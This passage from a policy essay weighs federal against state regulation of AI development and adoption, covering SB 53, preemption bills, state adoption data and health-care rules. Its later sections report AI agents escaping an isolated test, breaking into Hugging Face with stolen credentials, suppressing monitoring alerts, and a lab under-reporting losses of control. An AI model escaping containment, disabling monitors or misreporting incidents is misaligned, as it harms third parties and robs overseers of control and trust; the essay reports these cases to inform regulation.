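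Eight state legislators and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in an open letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*. They argue that American and Chinese companies train similar models by similar methods, so any lead will be small and short. They also call the cost of regulation trivial for trillion-dollar companies, and point out that China regulates AI more heavily at the national level and has kept catching up.

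Their first point is the weakest, since even a short lead could matter a great deal if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The point about cost is much stronger, at least for the laws states have passed, since a developer can do most of the required work without holding back a model.

The competition argument also depends more on how strict a rule is than on who writes it. A three-month delay would set developers back just as much under a federal rule as under a state one. So far the federal government has been the one to interfere with releases. In June 2026 it blocked foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, and Transformer reports that it also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) had already described the administration's testing agreements as a sharp change from putting speed first to beat China.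 A supporter of federal control can answer that Washington at least considers both sides of the trade-off, because it is responsible for defence as well as commerce. That is true, but it doesn't assure developers that federal decisions will be quicker.

Critics of state laws have a better argument in diplomacy. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, and a foreign government that wants common rules on testing needs a partner who can commit the whole country. *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum* (Grillaert, 2025) introduces an article in which Grillaert, Wm Matthew Kennedy and Chinasa T. Okolo argue that leaving the lead to the states weakens American influence and diplomacy abroad. CSIS found that countries and U.S. states already disagree on basic definitions and on which models to cover, so agreement would be hard even without many negotiators.

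This is a good reason for Congress to pass a law, but a much weaker reason to override the states' laws first, because nothing in SB 53 prevents American diplomats from agreeing on common tests with Britain or China. If a treaty did conflict with a state law, the treaty could override it, as a federal statute can.

### Can small firms cope with many rules?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that a patchwork of burdensome state rules would be "quite bad". Frazier and Thierer quote his complaint that OpenAI could hardly work out how to comply with fifty different sets of regulations. They think small companies would suffer more because they have fewer lawyers.

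The argument about small firms is sound but limited. Many compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. A $2 million audit costs 0.2 per cent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $1 billion, and 20 per cent for a firm with revenue of $10 million. If ten states each required a separate audit, the larger firm would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on audits and the smaller firm would owe twice its revenue.

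But the frontier laws address this problem by reserving their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Federal sponsors have taken a similar approach. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin praises the bill for covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. A start-up gains little from moving these duties to Washington if neither the state nor the federal version applies to it.

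Several of the complaints that do apply to small firms are about other laws. Thierer objects to differing definitions of "high risk" AI and "consequential decision", and to overlapping categories such as deployers and integrators. A small company selling hiring software in twenty states could well struggle with those. But states mostly use such terms in rules about products and their use, so this complaint, like Perault's about start-ups, is also an argument against state regulation of adoption.

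Thierer also points to Europe, where he says detailed technology rules "devastated" the digital economy. He cites two *Wall Street Journal* articles, on Europe's economic performance and its small share of the technology industry. His source for the harm to small innovators is a post from a16z, which invests in them. Europe does have few large technology companies, but it also differs from the United States in its capital markets, its languages and many other ways, so the gap alone doesn't show how much regulation contributed. Even a careful estimate of the damage from Europe's privacy law would be a poor guide to the effects of SB 53, because the privacy law applies to businesses of nearly every size that handle personal data, while SB 53 puts its main duties on a few very large ones.

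### Why states act on development anyway

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, though its members have drafted several. In 2025, Gonzalez and colleagues accused Frazier and Thierer of offering a "false choice" between one coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws. They saw the real alternative to state law as almost no lasting federal law, only executive orders that change with each president.

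The economic theory doesn't imply that a state should wait in those circumstances. In the first example above, New York's testing rule would gain the state $30 million and the rest of the country $170 million, so if Congress had done nothing, the country would be $200 million better off with the rule than without it. Fu and Phillips-Robins accept that a state may reasonably act when gridlock blocks Congress. A state may also want to force Congress to respond, show that an approach works, or strengthen its bargaining position on a later federal law.

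Federal legislators have borrowed from state laws. The Great American AI Act would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act appeared within weeks of the Illinois legislature passing its bill. Like that bill, it included outside audits. The later FRONTIER Act includes published risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, the main parts of the state laws.

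Thierer replies that states can't serve as laboratories when one or two large ones in effect set the rule for everybody. This is partly right, because a Californian law that makes a model safer also makes it safer in Texas, which leaves researchers no unaffected state for comparison. They can still learn whether companies are able to report an incident within 72 hours, what an audit costs and which definitions cause trouble. But most of that evidence doesn't exist yet, so although Congress has already copied language from state laws, it will have to wait to learn from their results.

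Another argument for having several regulators is that it is harder to capture or disable all of them at once, since a president cannot, for example, dismiss California's attorney general. CAISSI shows how exposed a single office can be. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models. ABC News found that by November the office had no permanent leader and officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people thought this reporting could bring the office more attention and money, while others feared that political staff would soften its findings.

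Grillaert, Kennedy and Okolo think states will probably be less able than Washington to resist pressure from the AI industry, and they use California as their example. The industry is an important employer and taxpayer there, and the state's legislators dropped outside evaluation from SB 53 before passing it.

Suppose each of three regulators has a 30 per cent chance of ignoring a serious violation. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three ignore it is about 3 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because the same companies lobby all three. But if each regulator also has a 30 per cent chance of adopting a rule that is far too strict, the chance that at least one does so is 66 per cent, and a developer with a single model may have to follow that rule everywhere. Having several regulators is therefore safer than having one only when neglect is the greater danger. Duties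 to publish and report do little damage if one state makes them too strict, so they suit a system with many regulators better than bans on release do.

### What if Congress only stops the states?

Critics of state laws agree that states should not regulate development, but they want different things from Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, want to replace the state rules with federal ones. Some supporters of safety rules accept this approach. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's strong audits and narrower preemption, according to Capitol Releases.

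A Senate draft would be tougher on developers than any of the three state laws. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that the draft would impose a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. Other members of Congress want federal duties without overriding state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes her planned bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and its Republican co-author, Celeste Maloy, wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

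In May 2025, Frazier and Thierer's priority was to take the power to regulate AI away from the states, through either preemption or a temporary moratorium on new AI rules. Congress could "eventually" add light duties such as minimum transparency standards, but they called those details "secondary" and defended this order even if it delayed any substantive federal action. In his testimony that September, Thierer went further towards federal oversight, with a larger role for CAISI, but he treated new safety rules as something Congress might consider. Perault wanted governments to leave model development alone, so he has even less reason to want a federal replacement for state laws.

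One way to tell these positions apart is by what they imply for SB 53 while a federal agency is still writing its rules. Someone who mainly wants good oversight of development would keep the state law until the federal one was working, while someone whose main aim is to stop state regulation would end it at once.

A federal law that only blocked state AI laws might also face legal problems. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private actors involved. The drafters of a moratorium could try to meet this requirement by giving companies a federal right to operate free of state AI rules, but they would have to word it carefully.

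If Congress preempted the states and did nothing else, several of the arguments for federal control would no longer apply. Cancelling Illinois's audits would not give a CAISI tester a security clearance, a larger budget or the right to examine a model. American diplomats would still have no federal standard to offer other governments. The arguments about delay, compliance costs and effects on people in other states would still apply, because removing a state's rule does address those problems. These burdens look small under current state laws. They could be large under a state ban on risky releases, and whether the country would be better off without the ban would depend on how much harm it prevented.

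The executive branch could still act, as it did with Mythos and Fable, but it has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, and ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. A company can leave such a pact, and the next president can drop it.

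Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. That could disappoint critics of state laws who hoped Washington would regulate lightly. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that a single national regulator can itself become a bottleneck for new technology, and a company can't avoid a federal ban on its model by moving to another state.

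## Are states better placed to decide how quickly AI is adopted?

Even if Congress alone regulated frontier development, states would still influence how soon patients, pupils and drivers encounter AI. Frazier wants them to have that influence. In *Trump AI Executive Order Protects Americans From Tower Of Babel Approach*, he writes that states may dictate "who uses AI, for what purposes, and subject to what limitations".

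The argument that states are better placed to set the pace of AI adoption is fairly convincing for services they already run or license, but weaker for ordinary business software, over which they have little control. The adoption figures also don't show that state law explains much of the variation between states.

### What can a state speed up or slow down?

No state sets a speed for AI adoption directly. States have a collection of older powers, most of which can push either way.

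| Power | A way to speed adoption | A way to slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional licensing | Let software do a task reserved for licensed people | Make a licensed person approve every result |
| Schools | Buy tutoring software and train teachers to use it | Keep it out of the lower grades |
| Insurance | Make insurers pay for care that uses AI | Forbid insurers to refuse treatment on a program's advice alone |
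| Procurement | Approve a list of products that any agency may buy | Require long tests before each purchase |
| Public employment | Give state employees AI tools and time to learn them | Ban the tools from government computers |
| Road rules | Allow cars with nobody at the wheel | Require a human driver in every car |
| Consumer protection | Spell out what a lawful product must disclose | Make companies pay for harm their products cause |
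| Training programmes | Offer free courses to workers and small firms | Leave them to learn alone |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Suspend a rule for a supervised trial | Keep the trial small and its conditions strict |

Licensing is probably the most powerful of these, because it can determine whether a use is legal at all. Reilly Stephens of the Liberty Justice Center, a nonprofit law firm, cites a Georgia law that allows AI eye exams for contact lenses. Insurance rules can also slow or speed adoption. Indiana restricted when health insurers may use AI (Free State Foundation, 2026), which slows the insurers' own adoption. A state could speed up a medical use by making insurers cover it, since few clinics will buy a tool they can't bill for.

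States are also large customers and employers. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study that sorts state AI policies by theme, lists guidelines for buying AI, training for state employees and tax incentives for AI start-ups. It also gives competition with other states as a motive, so some states are trying to speed up adoption.

A restriction doesn't always slow adoption. The StateScoop commentary *Congress must preserve state authority in AI governance* argues that states unable to manage the risks of AI "may avoid deploying transformative tools altogether". A school board may be more willing to buy an AI tool if it can require the vendor to protect pupils' data instead of relying on the vendor's promises.

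These powers cover only part of the economy, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that among American businesses using AI, 52 per cent use it for sales and marketing, 45 per cent for strategy and business development, and 41 per cent for IT. A shop in Ohio needs no licence to write advertisements with a chatbot, and the state would find it hard to make the shop wait. Federal agencies also control some of what states license. For example, the Food and Drug Administration regulates diagnostic software that counts as a medical device, regardless of a state medical board's view.

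### The case for local control

Supporters of state control first argue that people in different states want different things. The Washington Examiner's *Federalism doesn't end with artificial intelligence* says Texas, Tennessee and Florida have voters with strong views on liberty, privacy and the role of technology. It argues that if those voters want guardrails on AI, their leaders shouldn't need permission from Washington. States also have different industries. Tennessee was the first state to protect musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Stephens says California did much the same for Hollywood actors.

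Supporters also say that local officials know the settings where people will use AI. The StateScoop commentary describes states as "closer to local businesses" and able to act quickly when a new harm appears. Frazier gives the example of a school district deciding when teachers may use AI, which he calls "very much a community affair".

The district's policy doesn't change the model, so if the district bans a tutor that would have helped its pupils, children elsewhere can still use it. The district can also drop the ban later. Frazier links this to Justice Louis Brandeis, who praised the states as places to try out policies "without risk to the rest of the nation". Other states can copy what works and avoid what doesn't. Hodges and Cochrane (2025) make a related argument in *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They consider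 AI too complex and fast-moving for a single solution imposed from the top.

Trying a product in one state first limits the harm it can do, but also delays any benefits for the other states. Suppose a program that renews prescriptions makes a harmful mistake once in every 10,000 renewals, and nobody knows this yet. If the whole country used it for 100 million renewals, it would harm 10,000 people. If one state with 1 per cent of those renewals tried it first, it would harm 100. But if the program turned out to be safer than the doctors it replaced, patients in the other forty-nine states would have gone without it during the trial.

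A legislature may be responding to a local industry instead of to residents in general, which weakens the argument from local preferences. Stephens describes Tennessee's law as protecting country singers "from digital competition". Licensing raises the same problem, since members of a profession often sit on the board that governs it and may lose work to software. The argument from local knowledge doesn't favor states in particular. Frazier's example is a school district, and a state legislature that banned AI tutors statewide would overrule the districts that wanted them.

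Legislatures are also slow to reverse their mistakes, as Frazier points out. He wants state laws on AI to have clear aims, measurable results and an expiry date. Under his proposal, the federal standards agency NIST would collect the results from every state, and Congress could reserve funding or technical help for states that tested their laws properly. Otherwise a legislator in Ohio can find out that Georgia passed a law but not whether it worked. Colorado did replace its AI law within two years, but the original duty never took effect, so its effects could not be measured.

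Frazier is not sure that states make the best laboratories. In The Regulatory Review, he suggests that companies might run better experiments in competitive markets, especially in sandboxes where they work under flexible rules and share information with the state.

### Therapy in Illinois, prescriptions in Utah

Two states have taken opposite approaches to AI in health care. In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Companies can't offer the public an AI therapist, and the state can fine them up to $10,000 per violation.

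Therapists in Illinois may still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, though they need a client's written consent before software records or transcribes a session. They may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations, make therapeutic decisions alone or detect a client's emotions. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts.

Utah has an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can relax state rules for a company during a trial. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews existing prescriptions. The trial began with about 190 common drugs and excluded pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system could renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one.

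Doctronic gave Utah's regulators a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI system's treatment plan matched the clinicians' 99.2 per cent of the time. That is encouraging, but the result came from the company, and an urgent-care visit is a different task from renewing a prescription. Agreeing with a clinician also doesn't prove that the patient did well.

The 250 checked renewals are closer to the real task, but 250 is a small sample for finding rare mistakes. Even if doctors found none, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which would mean 12,000 mistakes in a million renewals. To learn whether the system is safe, Utah would need to keep counting errors after doctors stopped checking every case. It would also need to know how often doctors make mistakes with renewals, because a system that makes some errors could still be an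 improvement.

Illinois's law will produce less evidence, because it bans the use that researchers would want to study. They could compare Illinois with Utah, whose 2025 law permits mental-health chatbots but requires companies to tell users they are dealing with AI and limits what companies can do with users' information. Other states could learn from whether people in Illinois came to less harm or had more trouble finding help, but Illinois and Utah differ in so many other ways that a simple comparison would be weak evidence of the ban's effects.

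The Illinois therapy ban mostly affects people in Illinois. An app company can comply by blocking users there, as OpenAI once did in Italy, and people in Indiana can still use the app. Frazier and Langrée, in *Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, say courts reviewing health measures ask whether a law is limited to the state's territory and whether it responds to a real risk to residents. They think Illinois's rules on AI in hiring are probably within the state's power, and the therapy law looks similar.

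However, Illinois has less control over the pace of adoption than the word "ban" suggests. The act covers services that companies offer as therapy, so residents can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot about a divorce. The state has slowed adoption by therapists and therapy companies much more than by people who want someone to talk to.

### Does state law explain who uses AI?

Between 17 and 20 per cent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Mental Floss' *Map Shows the U.S. States Where AI Use Is Surging* gives state figures from the same survey for January to March 2026. They ranged from 10.8 per cent in West Virginia to 23.2 per cent in Colorado. Arizona was second highest at 22.9 per cent, and Texas and Minnesota tied at 19.8 per cent.

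The exact order of the states means little. About 10 per cent of the businesses in the Census sample responded during the period that Bonney and colleagues studied, and Poleg warns in *Business AI use by state* that sampling variation limits precise comparisons between states. Colorado's lead over Arizona could easily be noise, though its lead over West Virginia is less likely to be. In November 2025, the Census Bureau also broadened the survey question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. Garcia Luna (2026) reports in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* that the share of businesses reporting AI use then jumped from about 10 to 20 per cent. A study of any state law that took effect around then could therefore mistake the effect of the new wording for a rise in adoption.

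Personal use also varies by state. Microsoft estimated that 40.6 per cent of working-age people use AI in the District of Columbia, 35.4 per cent in Texas, 34.1 in California, 32.9 in New York and 20.8 in West Virginia (Fortune, 2026). The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which covers only Anthropic's own model, Claude, found that the District's share of American use was 3.82 times its share of the working-age population. Utah, California, New York and Virginia had the next highest ratios.

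Most of this variation seems to have little to do with legislation. In *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, the technical paper behind Microsoft's figures, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the data on AI use from one state at a time. They then predicted use in that state's counties from the age of the population, how urban each county was, and the patterns in the rest of the country. Across 1,602 large counties, these predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the estimates that used all the data, and differed from them by an average of 2.0 percentage points.

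If state laws strongly affected how many people used AI, predictions that ignored each state's laws should have been less accurate than they were. The test isn't conclusive, because Misra and colleagues adjusted both sets of estimates in the same way for internet and device access, which makes them look more alike. They also warn against interpreting their results as causal. But other evidence also suggests that state laws have a weak effect. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the mix of jobs in a state plays a key role in how much people there use Claude. Garcia Luna found that businesses with no plans to use AI most often said it didn't apply to their work. About 20 per cent had safety concerns, and a similar share didn't know enough about what AI could do.

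Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, thinks that regulation may even help adoption. Its *State level AI laws may drive adoption of AI tools* compared the number of AI laws in each state with how often people there searched for AI tools, and concluded that legislation doesn't hinder public interest and may increase it. The comparison is weak evidence, because searching for a tool is different from using it, and a count of laws treats a rule on campaign videos the same as a rule on hospitals.

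Differences in the age of states' populations could also explain the pattern. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Dawson, Desouza and Picavet, 2026) finds that younger, wealthier states pass more AI legislation. Misra and colleagues find much higher AI use in counties with many people aged 18 to 24. States with young populations could therefore have both more laws and more users even if the laws had no effect on adoption.

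*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) has a better design for separating a law's effect from other influences in a state. It tests whether candidates used less AI-made content after their state's law on it took effect, compared with candidates in the same state before the law and candidates elsewhere in the same year. Campaigns are a narrow case, but researchers could use the same method to study hospitals or schools. They would need states to adopt similar rules at different times, which a single national rule would prevent.

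### Would slower states fall behind?

In December 2025, Frazier argued that uneven adoption could divide the country. Cities got electricity decades before many rural states did, and he blames the delay for wide gaps in income and life expectancy. He fears "AI abysses", meaning regions with little AI talent and few resources. He also says that the states rushing to regulate AI have the highest adoption rates, and accuses them of keeping other states from catching up.

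Whether that last claim is true depends on the measure. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and led the Census ranking in early 2026. California and New York were among the heaviest users of Claude per person in 2025. But New York came 38th in the Census ranking, and Microsoft's estimates put Texas ahead of both California and New York. These states also can't do much to hold back AI adoption in West Virginia unless their rules change or delay products for everyone, which rules about their own schools and hospitals wouldn't do.

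The gaps between states in their use of Claude have been shrinking. According to Anthropic (2026), the five states with the highest use per person accounted for 24 per cent of the total in February 2026, down from 30 per cent the previous August. But the pace has slowed, and Anthropic now estimates that states will reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, rather than the two to five it estimated earlier.

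A delay of several years could matter if people get better at using AI with practice. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher in their conversations, after accounting for the task, the model and the country, though it used Claude to judge which conversations succeeded. These people may have learned from experience, or early users may have been more skilled to begin with. If experience is the reason, a state that keeps AI out of its schools for five years could leave its pupils behind even after it lifts the ban.

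The gap in AI use is larger within states than between them. Misra and colleagues estimate that 32.9 per cent of working-age people in metropolitan counties use AI, compared with 16.2 per cent in rural ones. That gap is wider than the one between Texas and West Virginia. Moving authority from the states to the federal government would not help a rural county in Texas unless the federal government also paid for better internet access or training.

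Frazier's remedy is mostly help of this kind. His proposed Office of AI Adoption would include an Adoption Corps, whose members would teach their neighbours and local businesses to use AI. This could help some of the businesses that know too little about the technology. Poorer states might struggle to pay for such a scheme, which is a good reason for Congress to fund it. But Congress could do so without taking any power from the states. A state that wanted to keep AI out of therapy could still accept trainers for its farmers and shopkeepers.

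### Rules on use also cross borders

A firm that sells one product across the country may care more about how many state rules there are than about how each is classified. Most of the state AI bills that Frazier has counted concern local uses, so leaving adoption to the states leaves most of the patchwork of state rules in place. The Free State Foundation's examples from early 2026 include a Hawaii bill that would make companies using AI test their systems for discrimination and keep records, a Minnesota bill against using certain consumer data to set prices, and a New York bill that would make companies liable for harm from chatbots that give medical or legal advice. None of these bills regulates the training of frontier models, but a company operating in all three states would have to deal with each of them if they passed.

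The burden of a state rule depends partly on whom it addresses. Ohio can regulate how its radiologists use AI software without requiring the software company to change its product. A rule about how the software behaves would force the company to build a separate version for Ohio or change the product everywhere. The argument for local control applies much better to the rule for radiologists. Rules about a product's design are harder to classify as regulating development or adoption, particularly when the product is a chatbot.

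Preempting state rules on AI use might not make the rules uniform. The StateScoop commentary predicts that state and local agencies would instead write their own conditions into contracts, creating another patchwork of requirements.

AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, are harder for individual states to regulate. In The Regulatory Review, Frazier points out that agents move across the internet to book travel or coordinate projects, and that states could disagree about when an agent must reveal that it isn't human. Suppose a woman in Georgia asks an agent to arrange a trip, and it deals with a hotel in Illinois and a car rental firm in Utah. If all three states had disclosure rules, the agent's developer would have to work out which applied to each message. The developer would probably make the agent disclose everywhere, so the strictest state's rule would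 also affect people in states that had chosen looser ones.

A disclosure rule would place little burden on people in other states, since an agent can add a sentence to its messages. Requiring a person to approve every purchase would interfere much more with what they could do. The R Street Institute's *Congress should lead on AI policy, not the states* argues more broadly that AI depends on a national digital infrastructure when people use it, as well as when developers train it. Frazier and Langrée give the example of an Illinois law against selling AI-made likenesses without permission, which might restrict speech far outside the state because companies could need permission from people who don't live there.

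States can sometimes regulate a service that crosses their borders. A doctor who treats patients by video generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is, and a state could apply the same rule to software that renews prescriptions. That rule works because a patient is in one place at a time. An AI agent negotiating with businesses in five states has no equivalent location, so Congress has a better claim to write the basic rules for agents than for AI in classrooms.

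### Frazier's claim for Congress

Frazier's writing doesn't settle who should control the pace of adoption. In his essay on first principles, he wanted the federal government to govern the "direction and pace of AI advances", which may mean only frontier research. In December 2025 he went further and called for Congress to have primary authority over diffusion. He was responding to the same executive order that he praised elsewhere for letting states decide who uses AI and for what.

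The draft bill he published that September already contained the idea. It declares federal primacy over the development and diffusion of AI, and describes diffusion as "the spread and adoption of AI technologies". Yet it also protects state rules on use, including bans on some uses by the police, and such bans slow the spread of AI.

Suppose Congress decided that every American should have access to AI therapy, and Illinois kept its ban. Under the September draft, Illinois would have a good argument that its ban was a protected rule on use, since the ban doesn't require anyone to alter a model. Frazier's December position would give Congress the final say.

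## Where does development end and adoption begin?

Illinois's ban on AI therapy is easy to classify as a rule on adoption, because a company can comply by blocking users in Illinois without changing its model. Other state rules affect both how companies build models and how people use them. Assigning development to Congress and adoption to the states leaves it unclear who should make several of these rules, and settles the rest on grounds that have little to do with the reasons for splitting authority.

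### Rules that could go either way

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Choosing data is part of development, so if development were left to Congress, this law would be Congress's to make. The Great American AI Act would preempt AB 2013, according to a document from Representative Trahan's office that Roll Call describes. Yet AB 2013 doesn't tell developers which data to use, and publishing a summary doesn't change the model that people in other states get.

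xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013 suggests one way the law could affect people elsewhere. The company argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). If rivals could learn a lot from the summaries, developers might spend less on finding good data, and models everywhere would be worse. But a high-level summary is unlikely to reveal that much. The split would therefore take away a California law that has very little of the cross-border effect Frazier worries about. California could also get some of the same information by refusing to buy school software from vendors that don't describe their training data. That would be a rule on public purchasing, which Frazier leaves to the states.

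Rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, are harder to classify. Suppose a state requires these apps to remind users every hour that they aren't talking to a person, to show a crisis line to anyone who mentions suicide, and not to flatter users into depending on them. A company could add the reminder and the crisis line by changing the app. But models learn to flatter partly in post-training, when developers reward answers that people like, so the company might have to retrain the model to comply with the third rule. The Great American AI Act treats setting training objectives as development. A court could therefore decide that Congress controls the rule on flattery and the state controls the other two, even though all three protect the same users.

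Bans on tools that make fake nude images look like rules on a product, which states could still make if they regulated only adoption. A company such as xAI, which is fighting Minnesota's ban in court, can filter what its service produces. But a developer that publishes an image model's weights can't filter what other people make with them, so a ban that made it liable would force it to train the model differently or not publish it.

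The federal draft covers only work done before a model is deployed, so it would apply to the medical software firm's training on radiological images only if the fine-tuned version counted as a new model. Leaving this kind of fine-tuning to Ohio would do little harm. But if the states controlled all fine-tuning, they would also be in charge when a company trained an open-weight model to stop refusing questions about pathogens, which could endanger people in every state.

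AI companies also use their own models at work. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. California could require a person to supervise such agents and call this a rule on how a California business uses AI. But if the agents help build the next model, the rule would also regulate development. The federal draft would require developers' published frameworks to cover the risks of internal use, so Congress would be regulating at least part of this subject.

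Local governments can limit training without passing any rule on AI. Suppose a county rejects a data centre because of its noise and water use, and the developer can find room for only 50,000 chips instead of 100,000. A training run the size of Grok 4's would then take about 204 days instead of 102. That could delay a model for the whole country by more than any of the three frontier laws would. Few people would call the zoning decision a rule on AI development, and the data centre might have been used to serve users as well as to train models. If the county instead approved the building on condition that nobody trained a frontier model there, it would clearly be regulating development. A federal ban on state and local development rules would probably block that condition but not the refusal, even though the refusal takes away more computing power.

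### Harm before anyone adopts the model

The proposed split works best if a model does no harm until people start using it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. California alleges that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 actions.

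Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI found out days later from Hugging Face.

Other incidents appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five AI companies. The incidents include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The news stories the nonprofits cite attribute the first two to OpenAI's systems and the false report to an Anthropic model.

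Regulating adoption doesn't protect a state's residents from accidents during testing. Even if Nevada banned every use of AI within its borders, an agent that escaped from a test in San Francisco could still break into a Reno hospital's computer systems. Protecting residents from dangerous work nearby is a normal use of a state's police power. For example, a state can regulate how a chemical plant stores its chemicals even if the plant sells them nationwide.

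Frazier's argument about training costs is weaker here too. A developer can't afford fifty versions of a frontier model, but it runs its tests in particular data centres with particular staff. If California required better isolation, developers there would change how they test, and Texans would get the same model, perhaps a little later. A developer that objected could move its tests to another state.

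A supporter of the split could reply that an escaped agent can cross state lines in seconds, so California's rule wouldn't protect Californians from a test in Nevada. This is a good argument for a federal rule on isolating tests, but it doesn't justify stopping California from regulating its own laboratories in the meantime.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law covers public nuisance, which means interfering with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

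Most of the alleged conduct took place during development. Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also allegedly failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

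Removing safeguards for a test isn't careless in itself, because testers can't find out whether a model can hack a server if it refuses to try. But a model without safeguards needs stronger isolation and closer monitoring, so the allegations about those precautions are more serious.

The state also accuses OpenAI of deception. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's claim that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages.

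OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards, the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. OpenAI had already acknowledged in an August report that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. It said it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

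Pusateri's point about other companies has some support. Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. A common failing doesn't excuse OpenAI, but it shows a weakness of regulating by lawsuit. An order against OpenAI wouldn't bind Anthropic or Google, while a statute could cover all three.

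California wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, return any money it obtained improperly, and pay $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face.

The court order that California wants could matter more than the money, because a judge could tell OpenAI how to isolate and monitor its experiments. SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, leaves those decisions to the company. If California proves its allegations, a law that doesn't mention AI could give the state more control over development than SB 53 does.

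### How can general law govern development?

Perault's comparison with hammers leaves out part of the law. Courts punish people who attack others with hammers, but they can also make a manufacturer pay if a badly designed hammer breaks and injures someone. Bonta made a similar point about cars and toys, and described the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

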